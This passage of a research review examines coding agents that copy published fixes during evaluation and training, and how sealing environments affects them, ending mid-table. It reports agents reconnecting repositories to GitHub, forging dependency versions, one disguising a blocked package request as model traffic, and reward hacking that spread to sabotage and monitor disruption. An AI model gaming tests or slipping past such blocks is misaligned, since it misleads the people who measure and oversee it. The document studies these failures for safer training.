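In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 public tasks, 141 of them mainly because the tests checked unstated requirements. In one task, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions led agents to report "Sample.app" when an application's name was unreadable, but the test expected "Sample". No agent had solved the task until engineers added the missing rule. All five systems they then tested solved it.

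Some of the 14 points that Opus 4.8 lost on Pro may therefore be due to bad tests and not an inability to fix bugs. Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the 642 repaired tasks with the network closed except for the connection to the model. It may have remembered some of the fixes instead of deriving them, because they are older than the model.

#### Leaks that remain

Other faults make the gap too small. The models could still use what they remember, and Cursor's strict harness left the package registries open, which might have let an agent get a newer release of the package it was repairing.

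Agents can also cheat in new ways after losing the network. Dan and colleagues found that some agents built a fake dependency when they couldn't download the real one. Gemini did this on three tasks, and Opus 5 and Inkling, another model, each forged a module version. These runs all passed the tests on the agent's own machine but failed when the team applied the agent's patch to a clean copy. Sealed scores may be too high on benchmarks that don't run this second check.

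### How far to trust the counts

Auditors' counts of copying also have problems. Jain doesn't report how often the auditing agent agreed with human readers. To check their judges, Ludwig and colleagues hand-labelled only Qwen's runs, on 100 Multilingual tasks under each of the four conditions. Agreement on successes averaged 82.3%, a little lower than on attempts, and was weak in two cases.

With the standard prompt and no network, the human readers found successful exploits in 24 of 100 runs and the judges found them in 30, but only 12 runs were in both groups. Most successes in that condition involved memory, and readers can only guess whether a run used it.

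The other weak spot is the prompt that demanded an original solution, which probably worked less well than the main table suggests. With that prompt and the network on, the humans found successful exploits in 33 of 100 runs and the judges in only 10. The humans had counted 88 under the standard prompt, so by their count the demand for originality cut copying by a little over 60%, while the judges' figures for the same runs imply almost 90%. These numbers don't apply to the whole benchmark, because the team favoured tasks whose results differed between conditions.

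The prompt might also have made recall harder to detect. The judges looked for passages where the agent said it was remembering upstream code, and a model told not to do that might stop mentioning it while still using what it knows. That could explain why, with the network off, the stricter prompt sharply cut apparent recall without lowering the score. Another possible explanation is that the model could solve those tasks without remembering any upstream code.

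Small changes to instructions can also increase copying. Jain's team saw more attempts when they told the model to keep working without stopping, which is a normal instruction for an agent with a long task.

Definitions account for some of the differences between studies, since Gui, for example, wouldn't count recall at all. But studies that looked for much the same thing still got very different results:

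| Study | What the agents could reach | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | The web, in early runs that the team later discarded | DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the upstream fix in 71% of runs |
| *DoGBench* | Public pull requests, in an earlier version of the benchmark | 31% of runs retrieved the source pull request |
| *GameLogicBench* | The open network | Four of five configurations retrieved upstream source |
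| Dan and colleagues | The open network | Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs |
| *Evaluating AGENTS.md* | The web | No copying |

Agents also copy on tasks other than bug fixes. *DoGBench* (2026) tests them on writing documentation, and they found the pull requests even though the source projects' identities were hidden. Another 6% of runs copied from other agents' earlier trajectories stored on the same machine. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), which covers video game rules, all four configurations that retrieved upstream source code scored higher with network access than without it.

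At the other extreme, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (February 2026) let agents use the web on SWE-bench tasks, checked by hand for copying, and found none. Web access made up less than 1% of the agents' actions. The study included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older than the models in Cursor's audit. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) also found no significant reward hacking by the company's own models, after staff removed the leaked history from the benchmarks and reviewed the runs with a judge model and by hand.

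Age alone doesn't explain the pattern. Opus 4.8 found the fix on the web in 57% of its runs, while the newer Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 5%. The two teams used different harnesses, and Opus 5 worked on repaired tasks with clearer instructions, which may have reduced the need to look up the fix.

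## Does training on tasks with reachable answers teach agents to look for them?

Opus 4.8 found the published fix on the web in more than half of its runs at Cursor, while some other models hardly ever copied. Training may explain part of that difference. If a copied fix earns the same reward as an original one, training should make copying more common, and the best available comparison suggests that it does. Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model twice, once with a penalty for looking up fixes and once without. On three benchmarks, the version trained without the penalty tried to look up the fix in 38% of its runs, compared with 1% for the version trained with it. There is less evidence on whether agents carry the habit into work where no fix exists, or whether it makes them misbehave in other ways.

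### Why a copied fix gets full credit

The recipe that Poolside used for its Laguna models shows how this happens. The reward is the usual 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, apart from small deductions. The trainer runs a group of attempts at each task and gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = its own reward − average reward of the other attempts

The average gives longer attempts more weight. Training then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) the agent wrote in an attempt with a positive advantage, and lowers it when the advantage is negative. In an attempt that copied the fix, those tokens include the search, the command that opened the fix and the retyped lines.

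Suppose eight attempts have equal length and two of them pass, one by deriving the fix and one by copying it. Both passing attempts get the same advantage, 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. If seven of the eight had passed, each pass would have an advantage of only 0.14. A copied fix is therefore reinforced six times as strongly on a task that agents usually fail as on one they usually pass.

Poolside's choice of tasks adds to this. The company drops tasks that the starting model always or never solves, and samples the rest in proportion to their failure rate, so a task with a 10% pass rate comes up nine times as often as one with a 90% pass rate. This is a sensible use of computing power, but it concentrates training on the tasks where copying helps most. A task the model could never solve by itself may also pass the filter if the fix is reachable and the model sometimes copies it.

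### How much is it worth to search first?

A simple model gives a rough idea. The numbers in it are illustrations, not measurements.

Suppose an agent solves a task unaided with probability *d*. A published fix exists with probability *p*, and if it exists, the agent finds it with probability *q*. The agent searches first, copies any fix it finds, and otherwise does the work itself. It passes with probability *pq* + (1 − *pq*)*d*, compared with *d* if it doesn't search. Searching therefore raises its chance of passing by *pq*(1 − *d*), before accounting for the time and steps the search takes.

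With *q* = 0.8, the gain before costs is:

| Chance of solving the task unaided (*d*) | Every task has a published fix (*p* = 1) | One task in 20 has one (*p* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.036 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.024 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

Searching for existing answers should therefore help most on hard tasks. An agent that solves 90% of its tasks can raise its success rate by at most 10 percentage points this way, compared with 90 points for an agent that solves 10%. If training teaches agents to search for answers, they should do it more as tasks get harder.

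The habit of searching first should also backfire where few published fixes exist. Suppose the steps used by a search would add 0.03 to expected reward if the agent spent them on the code instead. For an agent that solves 40% of tasks unaided, searching first raises expected reward by a net 0.45 when every task has a published fix, and lowers it slightly when only one in 20 does. Training tasks are close to the first case. In Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026), the largest source of software engineering tasks is about 38,000 real commits from about 17,000 repositories, and the next largest is merged pull requests. An agent repairing a company's private code is much closer to the second case.

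A sealed environment does not change *p* but pushes *q* towards zero. Poolside now partly seals its training environments by selectively blocking network access, to give agents fewer ways to hack the reward.

The model makes at least two simplifying assumptions. It assumes that a copied fix always passes and that the agent can't tell which kind of task it has. A good engineer searches for an existing fix when a bug is in a popular library but not when it is in code that only their company has. An agent could learn to do the same, and then the habit of searching would be harmless or even useful. But if nearly all its training tasks have published fixes, it gets little practice at telling the two kinds of task apart.

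The three models that Ludwig and colleagues tested don't seem to make the distinction well, since they kept looking for fixes on DeepSWE, whose tasks are original. But those tasks involve software projects, and a search may have looked reasonable to an agent that didn't know who wrote the tasks.

### What happened during training

#### Qwen3-Coder-Next

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Qwen team trained an open-weight coding model on bugs from real projects. The team knew about the SWE-bench leak, so before training it removed each repository's later commits and its link to the online original. The agents kept network access because they needed it to install packages and read documentation.

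In the later stages of reinforcement learning, agents found new ways to get the fix. Some tried to reconnect the local repository to GitHub, and others tried to download the project's history again. The team believed that nobody had reported this behaviour before.

The team then added a blocker, which stopped any command that combined a link to the task's repository with a network tool and told the agent why. The team plotted SWE-bench Verified scores over the course of training, with and without the blocker. Without it, agents got better at retrieving the fix as they became more capable. After reading trajectories from the run with the blocker by hand, the researchers concluded that they had effectively eliminated the copying. The average attempt in that run also grew from 50 turns to 130, which the team took as a sign that the model was learning to work on longer problems.

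The timing is good evidence that the rewards taught agents to look for answers. The agents all started with the same cleaned repositories, and the new routes to the answers appeared after many rounds of rewards. But better agents are also better at using the command line, so some of the increase could have come from skill rather than a stronger inclination to search. The team also didn't publish how often agents copied in each run.

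#### The run with a penalty for lookup

The same team gave counts in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which covers the training of another model, Qwen-Turbo. The team used a monitor that checked each trajectory for signs that the agent had looked up the answer, such as a search for the original pull request, and reduced the reward when it found any. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer searched a sample of trajectories for new ways of getting the answer, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list.

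The table compares the model trained with the monitor to the one trained without it. The pass rate is the sum of the passes with and without lookup.

| Benchmark | Monitor in training | Tried lookup (%) | Passed without lookup (%) | Passed with lookup (%) | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 51.5 | 36.5 | 41.4 | 77.8 |
| | Yes | 2.1 | 65.0 | 0.7 | 65.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | No | 31.2 | 50.7 | 23.8 | 74.5 |
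| | Yes | 1.6 | 66.3 | 0.8 | 67.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | No | 30.6 | 33.4 | 20.6 | 54.0 |
| | Yes | 0.2 | 50.3 | 0.1 | 50.4 |

On an ordinary leaderboard, the model trained without the monitor would have looked better on all three benchmarks, by 12 points on Verified and 4 to 7 points on the others. But as training went on, a growing share of its passes depended on lookup. The team says the model's performance without lookup "exhibits a sharp late-stage degradation", which the monitored run avoided.

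These figures don't show that the unmonitored model forgot how to fix bugs, because the team counted every pass that involved lookup as a failure, including passes the model could have managed alone. Among the runs with no lookup, the unmonitored model passed about 75% on Verified and the monitored one about 66%. On Pro the two were within about 2 points of each other. The unmonitored model may have looked up answers mainly on harder tasks, which would raise its pass rate on the remaining runs, but the collapse could still be mostly a rise in copying and not a loss of skill.

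A bigger problem is that the team used the same monitor to punish lookup in training and to count it afterwards. A model trained this way could learn ways to look up answers that the monitor doesn't recognise, and the 1% would not include them. The regular updates to the list make this less likely, but a check by a different judge or by human readers would be more convincing.

Even so, this is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on the question. The two training runs differed in whether they rewarded lookup, and the resulting models behaved very differently. This supports the claim that rewarding lookup makes it more common. It doesn't show whether the model trained without the monitor would also have searched for fixes when working on private code, because all the tests came from benchmarks with published fixes.

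Sealing had made some routes to existing solutions less useful, but not all. Before the runs with the monitor, the team reviewed Qwen-Turbo's attempts on its training tasks. The team had already removed later commits and turned off the network for tasks that didn't need it. Agents still searched the commit history in 21% of attempts, and those attempts passed slightly less often than average. Agents retrieved part of an existing solution in only 4% of attempts, but 72% of those passed, compared with 60% overall. These are correlations, and agents may search most when they are stuck, which would hide some of the benefit of searching.

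#### Other training runs

Agents can copy solutions during training without network access. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that took fixes from the repository's history, and one that copied the function it was supposed to write from a leftover build folder. In response, the team removed the history that exposed fixes, the leftover build files, and the installed copies of the target projects.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce the habit, however. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, describes a test set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The group found it harder than expected to get models to hack through reinforcement learning. It suspects that Alibaba's Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one coding problem to another. When it instead trained models directly on examples, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised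 hacking much more readily.

This fits how reinforcement learning works, since it can strengthen only what an agent already does some of the time. An agent that never tries an exploit gets no reward for it. Agents may be more likely to try looking up a fix than to try most exploits, because developers look up fixes every day and models are trained on a great deal of what developers write.

### Searching when there is nothing to find

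If training creates a habit of looking for existing fixes, agents should look for them even where they can't find any. In November 2026 Gui tested this on nine models. The tasks were 20 changes to Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM (a set of tools for building compilers). They came from a private training pipeline, not a public benchmark. Each model tried each task three times.

Gui blocked the network, removed every later commit and deleted leftover data that an agent might have used to recover those commits. The agents could read the code but not edit it, and their task was to propose a plan. Every model had the same tools and instructions.

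Nearly every model looked for the answer at least once. Agents usually began with an honest attempt and turned to the repository's history when they got stuck. If that failed, some searched the version control system's internal storage and then the rest of the disk. How often models looked for answers varied greatly. Gui flagged both MiniMax models on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Gui flagged Kimi K2.7 Code on only one, the FFmpeg build repair, and excused the behaviour there.

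Models tried to find the answer more often on the less predictable tasks. None tried when the task was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice or add a missing file-type label in FFmpeg, but seven of the eight models other than Opus 4.8 tried when it was to fix a fault in how LLVM writes debugging information. This agrees with the simple model, in which searching is worth more on hard tasks.

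Gui measures difficulty indirectly, though, by the spread of rewards across repeated attempts, which is largest when an agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A task that every agent always fails would have no spread. Gui deliberately chose tasks with a large spread, so the results provide little evidence about tasks far beyond the agents' ability, where searching should help most.

#### Is it a learned shortcut?

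Gui concludes that the behaviour is a shortcut that models learned in training environments that leaked the answer. The experiment can't establish this, because Gui tested finished models and didn't vary their training. The common harness rules out differences in tools, but the models come from several companies and differ in training data, size and much else. To test Gui's conclusion, someone would have to train the same starting model on the same tasks, once with the answers reachable and once without, and then test both versions on tasks with no reachable answers.

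One of Gui's trajectories shows how hard it is to identify why an agent looks for existing answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was repairing a fault in the Linux code that combines network connections. It noted in its reasoning that benchmark builders often clone a repository at the base commit and that the fix might still be there. It searched the history, the network and the disk, found nothing, and went back to its plan. It could have learned this by being rewarded for finding fixes, or by reading about it, since the SWE-bench leak was on a public issue tracker in September 2025.

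Some of the flagged actions may also be innocent. The kernel's own guide includes instructions to check whether a bug is already fixed in mainline. Gui had installed neither kernel headers (files that describe the kernel's functions and data) nor other source code, so an agent that looked through the system's folders might have been looking for a definition rather than the answer. Several models also searched for commits that no branch points to, which is harder to explain as innocent.

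The results are therefore what we would expect if training had taught models a habit of searching for answers, but the models could also have picked up the idea from ordinary text and applied it too widely.

### Why did Opus 4.8 copy at Cursor but not in Gui's tests?

In Gui's 60 runs with Opus 4.8, the only flagged action was inspecting packages for the build-system repair. Gui takes this as a sign that recent Claude models no longer have the problem people reported in earlier ones. But Jain found that the same model copied in most of its successful runs.

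Web access probably explains much of the difference. Most of the copying that Cursor found was from public web pages, and Gui's agents couldn't reach the web. That explains why Opus didn't copy anything in Gui's tests, but it is less clear why it didn't try. Gui also flagged failed attempts to reach the upstream project, and other models made many of them. Opus may tend to look up fixes when it has a convenient way to search the web, and Gui's harness offered only file tools and a command line.

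Prompts could also matter, since an instruction to keep working increased copying at Cursor. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three prompts. Telling models not to cheat and specifying which actions counted as cheating cut it from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs, although four models cheated more under a stricter prompt. Gui's agents could only plan, so they couldn't run the tests, fail, and then look for another way to pass.

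The choice of tasks may also have mattered. If Opus could solve most of Gui's tasks unaided, it had little reason to search, whereas the unfair tests in SWE-bench Pro gave it a strong reason to do so.

Nobody has run Opus 4.8 on Gui's tasks with the web open, so we can't directly choose between these explanations, and they may all be partly right. Results for the older Opus 4.6 vary just as much. Its score in Cursor's tests barely changed when it lost access to the fixes. But according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of attempts at some tasks in an early version of METR's MirrorCode benchmark. MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, also describes runs on a web research test in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and searched for the answer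 key. Anthropic found that two of these attempts succeeded and 16 failed.

Gui's near-zero result is good news about Opus in one setting, but it is not strong evidence that the model has no habit of looking for answers.

### Does the habit spread to other behaviour?

An agent that learns to search too often is a nuisance. A more serious worry is that it learns something broader, such as that ignoring its developers' wishes is fine if doing so earns a reward.

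MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found that this can happen with other kinds of reward hacking (*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or in documents they trained it on, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

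The researchers then changed the training prompt to present reward hacking as acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. They call this technique inoculation prompting. A plausible explanation is that rewarding hacks also teaches the model to defy its developers, unless they have said hacking is allowed.

Later work suggests the wider effect is not easy to reproduce. AISI tried and got some misaligned behaviour, which *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes as inconsistent. It occurred mostly in tests of whether a model would disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague, and the overall rate was only about 4% to 12% in the best cases. In the paper's own experiments, two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, were trained to hack coding environments by reinforcement learning alone and showed no broad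 misalignment. The researchers say their environments are almost certainly less realistic than Anthropic's.

EleutherAI found that models from the same GPT-OSS family quickly generalised hacking from one coding problem to another. At least in these experiments, a model can therefore apply a hack widely across coding tasks without becoming malicious.

It is uncertain whether any of this applies to looking up fixes. In Anthropic's experiment, the models cheated by defeating the tests, for example by making the test program stop early and report success. An agent that copies a published fix usually produces working code and often breaks no instruction. If the wider effect comes from learning to defy the developers, lookup should cause less of it. Lookup might cause more if the prompt forbids it but training still rewards it.

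Developers could easily give agents permission to look up solutions, since that is a normal part of many engineering jobs. Permission might prevent the wider misbehaviour, but it probably wouldn't stop agents from learning to search first, since Anthropic's model kept hacking when its prompt allowed it.

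## What do agents lose by training without the internet, history and registries?

Training in a sealed environment can't reward an agent for copying fixes, but it also can't reward any other search for outside information, because those searches return nothing. An agent trained only this way may be worse at work that needs such information. Nobody has tested this directly. The closest evidence shows that current agents get less out of the web than they could, but it can't show that sealed training is the reason.

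An agent in a sealed environment gets an error when it requests a web page, and the wasted steps can reduce its reward. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a length penalty that can reduce a passing attempt's reward if the attempt is longer than a reference length, which Xiaomi takes from the passing attempts at the same task. Suppose two attempts pass, but one spent its first thousand tokens on failed downloads. If those tokens push it over the reference length, it gets less reward than the other, and training favours the attempt that never tried to download anything. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes a similar penalty for attempts that ran past a maximum number of turns.

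Without penalties like these, agents are under much less pressure to stop making pointless downloads. Training reinforces even a pointless download if the attempt passes, so the habit fades only if attempts that waste time on it pass less often. The models that Ludwig and colleagues tested kept looking for fixes with the network off, so their training, whatever environments it used, had not removed the tendency to search.

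Training without the internet probably puts an agent's skill at searching more at risk than its tendency to search. An agent can send a request without having learned to choose between two pages that disagree, or to check that a page's advice fits the software version it is working on. It would learn this from attempts where a good search led to a pass and a bad one to a failure, and a sealed environment produces no such attempts.

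### What each resource teaches

Engineers use the internet to read documentation and changelogs, which list what changed in each release of a program. An agent with the same access can learn to judge whether a page applies to the version at hand and is detailed enough to code from. Epoch AI's engineer had to do this to find the workaround for pip.

With a project's history, agents can learn to trace when and why a line changed, which matters most when an earlier change caused the bug. Trainers can keep that history available by deleting only the commits made after the base commit, as Xiaomi does. By contrast, *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) left the network on so that agents could install packages, but disabled the two standard commands for reading history, so its agents get little practice at finding out why the code looks the way it does.

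Registries let an agent install what a project needs, choose compatible versions, recover when an install fails, and check whether someone has already repaired a faulty dependency. Most training environments come with much of this work already done. The Qwen team had a separate agent turn each pull request into a working environment, and found the job hard enough to train a dedicated model for it. The coding agent then starts with most packages already installed.

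Agents trained in a sealed environment can also learn to fake a package when an install fails. Some of the agents that Dan and colleagues tested offline forged packages they couldn't download. In one run, Gemini also disguised a request to a Go package service as traffic to the model, the only connection left open, but the team's system refused it. A trainer who didn't check the results on a clean copy would have rewarded the forgeries.

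### The experiment nobody has published

A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one in a sealed environment and the other with documentation, earlier history and registries but no way to reach the fix. Both would then do work that needs outside information. No published study appears to have done this. The Qwen team came closest, with two pairs of training runs. One pair compared runs with and without a blocker that stopped agents from fetching the fix, and the other compared runs with and without a penalty that discouraged lookup. Neither pair compared a sealed environment with an open one, and the team compared the results only on ordinary bug fixes.

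Companies don't seem to have published deployment reports on this either, such as cases where an agent failed to search or wrongly assumed it was offline. This is only weak evidence that the problem is small, because such failures would be hard to notice. A user who gets an outdated answer doesn't see the search the agent could have made.

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) audits 24,000 trajectories from base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants or agents. Only 0.6% of the trajectories included any attempt to use the network, and only 41, about one in 600, looked for documentation. Models that search this rarely have little of the habit to lose in sealed training. But even in an open environment, they might be slow to develop it unless trainers first showed them examples of good research.

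### Search tools on tasks that need outside knowledge

The best indirect evidence comes from *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on which outside information should help. Its 500 tasks come from 246 GitHub repositories. Some are bug reports that an agent can understand only with information from another project, or with specialist knowledge of a field such as seismology or quantum physics. Others require the agent to adapt a whole codebase to a new version of a package, or to write a complete project from a specification.

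The researchers ran eight models without search tools in OpenHands, an open-source harness. They then added a web search tool and a page reader, and called this setup SearchSWE. They deleted later commits but kept earlier ones, and used a blocklist to stop agents from opening the target project's pages.

They also ran GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with two prompts, Codex's default and one that encouraged the agent to use search while coding. The scores below are resolve rates, except those for new projects, which are the share of tests passed.

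| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Average change for eight models after adding search tools (points) | GPT-5.4 in Codex, default prompt → search prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs that involve other projects | 200 | +1.3 | 46.2 → 55.2 |
| Bugs that need specialist knowledge | 72 | +3.4 | 41.7 → 61.1 |
| Moving to a new package version | 178 | +1.3 | 44.4 → 48.6 |
| Writing a project from a specification | 50 | +0.6 | 61.6 → 61.7 |
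| Mean of the four scores | | +1.6 | 48.5 → 56.7 |

Search tools helped seven of the eight models, but none gained more than 3 points on average, which is within the usual variation between two runs of the same agent. The consistent improvement across models is more convincing than any single gain. Among seven older models, four improved and three got worse.

The Codex result is more relevant to the worry about sealed training. With the search prompt, the agent searched the web about 2.8 times as often, used local tools a similar amount, and solved 14 more of the 72 specialist tasks. GPT-5.4 could evidently use outside information well, but it didn't look for enough of it with the default prompt. An agent that had learned in sealed environments that searching never helps would behave similarly.

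The same behaviour could have other causes. OpenAI may have tuned the default prompt for speed or ordinary bug fixes. The search prompt was also modelled on one that tells agents how to use and verify what they find, so better checking may account for part of the gain. Chen and colleagues describe the blocklist as part of SearchSWE, so it may not have covered Codex's own search. If it didn't, some of the gain may have come from copying.

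#### How searches go wrong

In 10 of the 32 comparisons, a model scored lower with search tools than without them. Searching more didn't reliably improve scores either.

In one task, an agent had to extend a weather-data package to fetch readings from every station at once. It needed to know exactly how a remote server handled request parameters, so it searched for the server's source code. It found only a help page, which said a request needed "just a timestamp". The agent took this literally, left out the station, and missed special cases that the source code would have shown.

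Another agent was repairing a project that used an old version of Django. It assumed the project used a newer version, searched for information about that version, and wrote code in the newer style, which broke the project's tests.

The last agent needed to know how a code-checking tool groups its checks into "families". Only one of the listed search results was relevant. The others were about architecture software, legal software and a government workforce programme. The agent fell back on a generic way of registering a plugin, and the plugin ended up registered twice.

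Sealed training could correct the Django mistake, because the installed version was on the machine and an agent with only local files has every reason to check them. But an agent can learn to reject vague help pages and irrelevant results only if its searches return something during training.

### Do habits from training carry over?

Training without the internet, history and registries should matter more if agents adapt closely to their training conditions than if they adjust easily to new ones. Researchers have studied this adaptation mostly by changing the harness.

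The Qwen team trained models on trajectories from several harnesses. More training in one harness kept improving results there, but the gains transferred weakly to others. Training in OpenHands helped little in SWE-agent, another open-source harness, though training in SWE-agent transferred moderately well to OpenHands.

Harnesses also differ in the format a model must use to call a tool. The Qwen team found that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose when it trained a model on more formats and kept the amount of data constant. When the team tested how well models followed the formats of five harnesses, GLM-4.7 scored 100% on one and 0% on another.

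Liu and Han cite a larger effect from work by Thangarajah and colleagues. Models trained on one harness's trajectories lost up to 29 points when they moved to another harness, while base models varied far less. This suggests that training created their dependence on the harness.

Xiaomi had the same concern, that training in a single harness might tie a model's strategies to it, so it trained its MiMo models on many small harnesses built from interchangeable parts. During training, the models' average score on DeepSWE in three harnesses they had not trained in, including Codex and Claude Code, rose from about 50% to 66%. Xiaomi's chart doesn't include a run trained in a single harness, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from variety. Poolside trains its Laguna models by reinforcement learning in the harness it ships to customers, and adds trajectories from other harnesses at an earlier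 stage of training.

By contrast, Liu and Han compared Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and found that switching harnesses changed about as many results as rerunning the same one. Among the exceptions, one Qwen model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode, apparently because the harness didn't continue answers that had hit a length limit.

The two sets of results may be consistent if training on varied conditions makes models flexible, since many companies now train that way. Trainers could then mix some open environments into mostly sealed training and lose little. But this is an analogy, because none of these experiments took away a resource such as the web and later gave it back. A model that copes with a new tool format may still be poor at judging sources.

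The choice of tools also strongly affects what agents do. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) compares how agents divided their turns among actions such as searching, editing and testing. The split differed at least 59 times as much between any two harnesses as between any two differently trained versions of the model in the same harness. Giving an agent a search tool might therefore make it search more, even after sealed training.

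#### Habits that test scores don't show

A model can do better on a benchmark and still behave in ways users don't want if its reward leaves out something they care about. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, trained SWE-1.6 with far more reinforcement learning than its previous model. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that it scored 11% higher on SWE-bench Pro. But when Cognition's staff used it, they noticed that it overthought problems and checked its own work too often.

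The model had also learned to search code with shell commands instead of the dedicated search tools, because the commands were more flexible and solved tasks faster. But users had to approve a command every 10 to 20 seconds, and complex commands made the model's actions harder to follow. Cognition attributes these habits to the large-scale reinforcement learning.

These habits show that training can produce behaviour that bothers users while the benchmark score goes up, though none of them involves the web. A weakness in using documentation could go unnoticed in the same way, since most coding benchmarks don't test for it.

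### The case that sealing costs little

Many deployed agents work in sealed environments too. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex's cloud version runs its set-up scripts with full internet access, then turns access off by default before the agent starts. OpenAI's reasons include prompt injection, where a web page contains instructions meant to hijack the agent, and the theft of code or passwords. Willison (2026) found in January that ChatGPT's container blocked general internet access from user code but let pip and npm install packages through internal copies of the registries.

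Other products give agents more access. Mistral's *sandbox environment* describes a coding agent that can go online to install packages, read documentation and call outside services. An agent trained in a sealed environment would suit the default version of Codex better than Mistral's product, while an agent trained in an open one might waste steps in Codex on requests that can't succeed. Ideally, an agent would first check what access it has, which it can learn to do only if its training includes both kinds of environment.

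Trainers may also be able to teach search separately from coding. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a base model into an assistant and agent, has one stage for search agents and another for coding agents. Xiaomi isolated its coding tasks from the network but included research trajectories in an earlier stage of training. Isolation also has practical advantages, because web pages change and services limit requests, so the same attempt might earn a different reward on another day. Xiaomi avoided these problems in its training for general office work too, by running local imitations of the software.

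Skills trained separately can be combined in one model. The Qwen team trained experts in software engineering, web development, question answering and ease of use, then trained a single model to reproduce what all four could do. None of them was an expert in web research, though, and a good researcher may not search well while coding. Chen and colleagues point out that research agents mostly write up information, whereas a coding agent must turn it into a precise change that works with the installed versions. GPT-5.4's gain from the search prompt also suggests that a model can underuse its search skills while coding. Nobody has published a test of whether web-research training improves how well agents search while coding.

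Models also know a lot of documentation before they start a task. Before agent training, the Qwen team trained its model on source code in 370 programming languages and web pages about programming, and it later added questions and answers based on documentation. An agent can also read the source of installed libraries. In the migration tasks in *BeyondSWE*, the new version of the package was already on the machine, which may be why search helped so little there.

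Ludwig and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that sealing costs little. Once their prompt forbade copying, network access added almost nothing on SWE-bench Multilingual.

### Why the network may look less useful than it is

Benchmarks that are easy to cut off from the network contain mostly tasks that don't need it. Chen and colleagues classify the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro as ones where the repository contains the necessary knowledge. Liu and Han, who ran their agents offline, dropped only the eight of Verified's 500 tasks whose solutions couldn't be checked without a public web service. Network access should add little on tasks like the remaining ones, whether or not it is useful elsewhere. The result from Ludwig and colleagues has another problem, because agents could read the stricter prompt as ruling out manuals as well as fixes.

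Because the tasks are old, a model's memory looks better on them than it would on new work. The Qwen team's training data ended on 30 September 2025. An agent built on that model may remember how a library worked when someone reported a bug in 2019, but it can't remember a release from 2026. People who use the agent at work are more likely to need the newer release.

Pass rates also don't measure partial progress. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tests models on open research problems in the theoretical sciences. With Qwen3.8-Max in Claude Code, web access left the number of solved problems at 5 out of 82 but raised the number of substantial partial results from 59 to 68. This is only weak evidence that web access helps, because switching from OpenCode to Claude Code without web access had lowered the number of partial results by the same amount.

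The most serious problem with these tests is that they measure how much the network helps current agents. If sealed training has left agents poor at using outside information, giving them the network will help little, and trainers may take this as a reason to keep the environments sealed. If Chen and colleagues had tried only the default prompt, GPT-5.4 would have seemed to benefit little from more searching.

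How much agents lose from sealed training also depends on the work they do afterward. On *BeyondSWE*, the prompt that encouraged searching raised scores by 19 points on bugs that needed specialist knowledge, but gave no gain on projects written from a complete specification. An agent that mostly fixes bugs inside one well-documented codebase may lose almost nothing, while one that maintains software built on fast-changing packages could lose much more.

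## Can access be restricted without cutting off ordinary research?

Access can be restricted without cutting off ordinary research, but only up to a point. Trainers can block the places that hold a task's published fix and leave documentation and packages open, and some teams now do this request by request. This takes much more work than turning off the network, because the fix is usually in more places than trainers first think of, and agents find the ones they missed. Simpler restrictions are easier to get right, but they take away more of what engineers use.

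### Five restrictions, from tightest to loosest

Verma gave a coding agent no network access (*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, 2026). Liu and colleagues at Snowflake and Jain at Cursor allowed package installation and almost nothing else. DeepSeek's trainers choose which online services each task can reach (Huang, Tang and colleagues, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, 2026). The Qwen team blocked only the task's own repository. Song and colleagues left the network open and disabled two commands that read a project's history. Cursor built its setup for evaluation, while the other teams used theirs for training.

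| Restriction | What it stops | Ordinary work it also stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Every online copy of the fix | Reading documentation, installing packages, running tests that contact a live service | Copies remain on the disk and in the model's memory |
| Package installation only | Pull requests, code-hosting sites and the rest of the web | Reading documentation, searching for an error message | A registry may supply a release that contains the fix |
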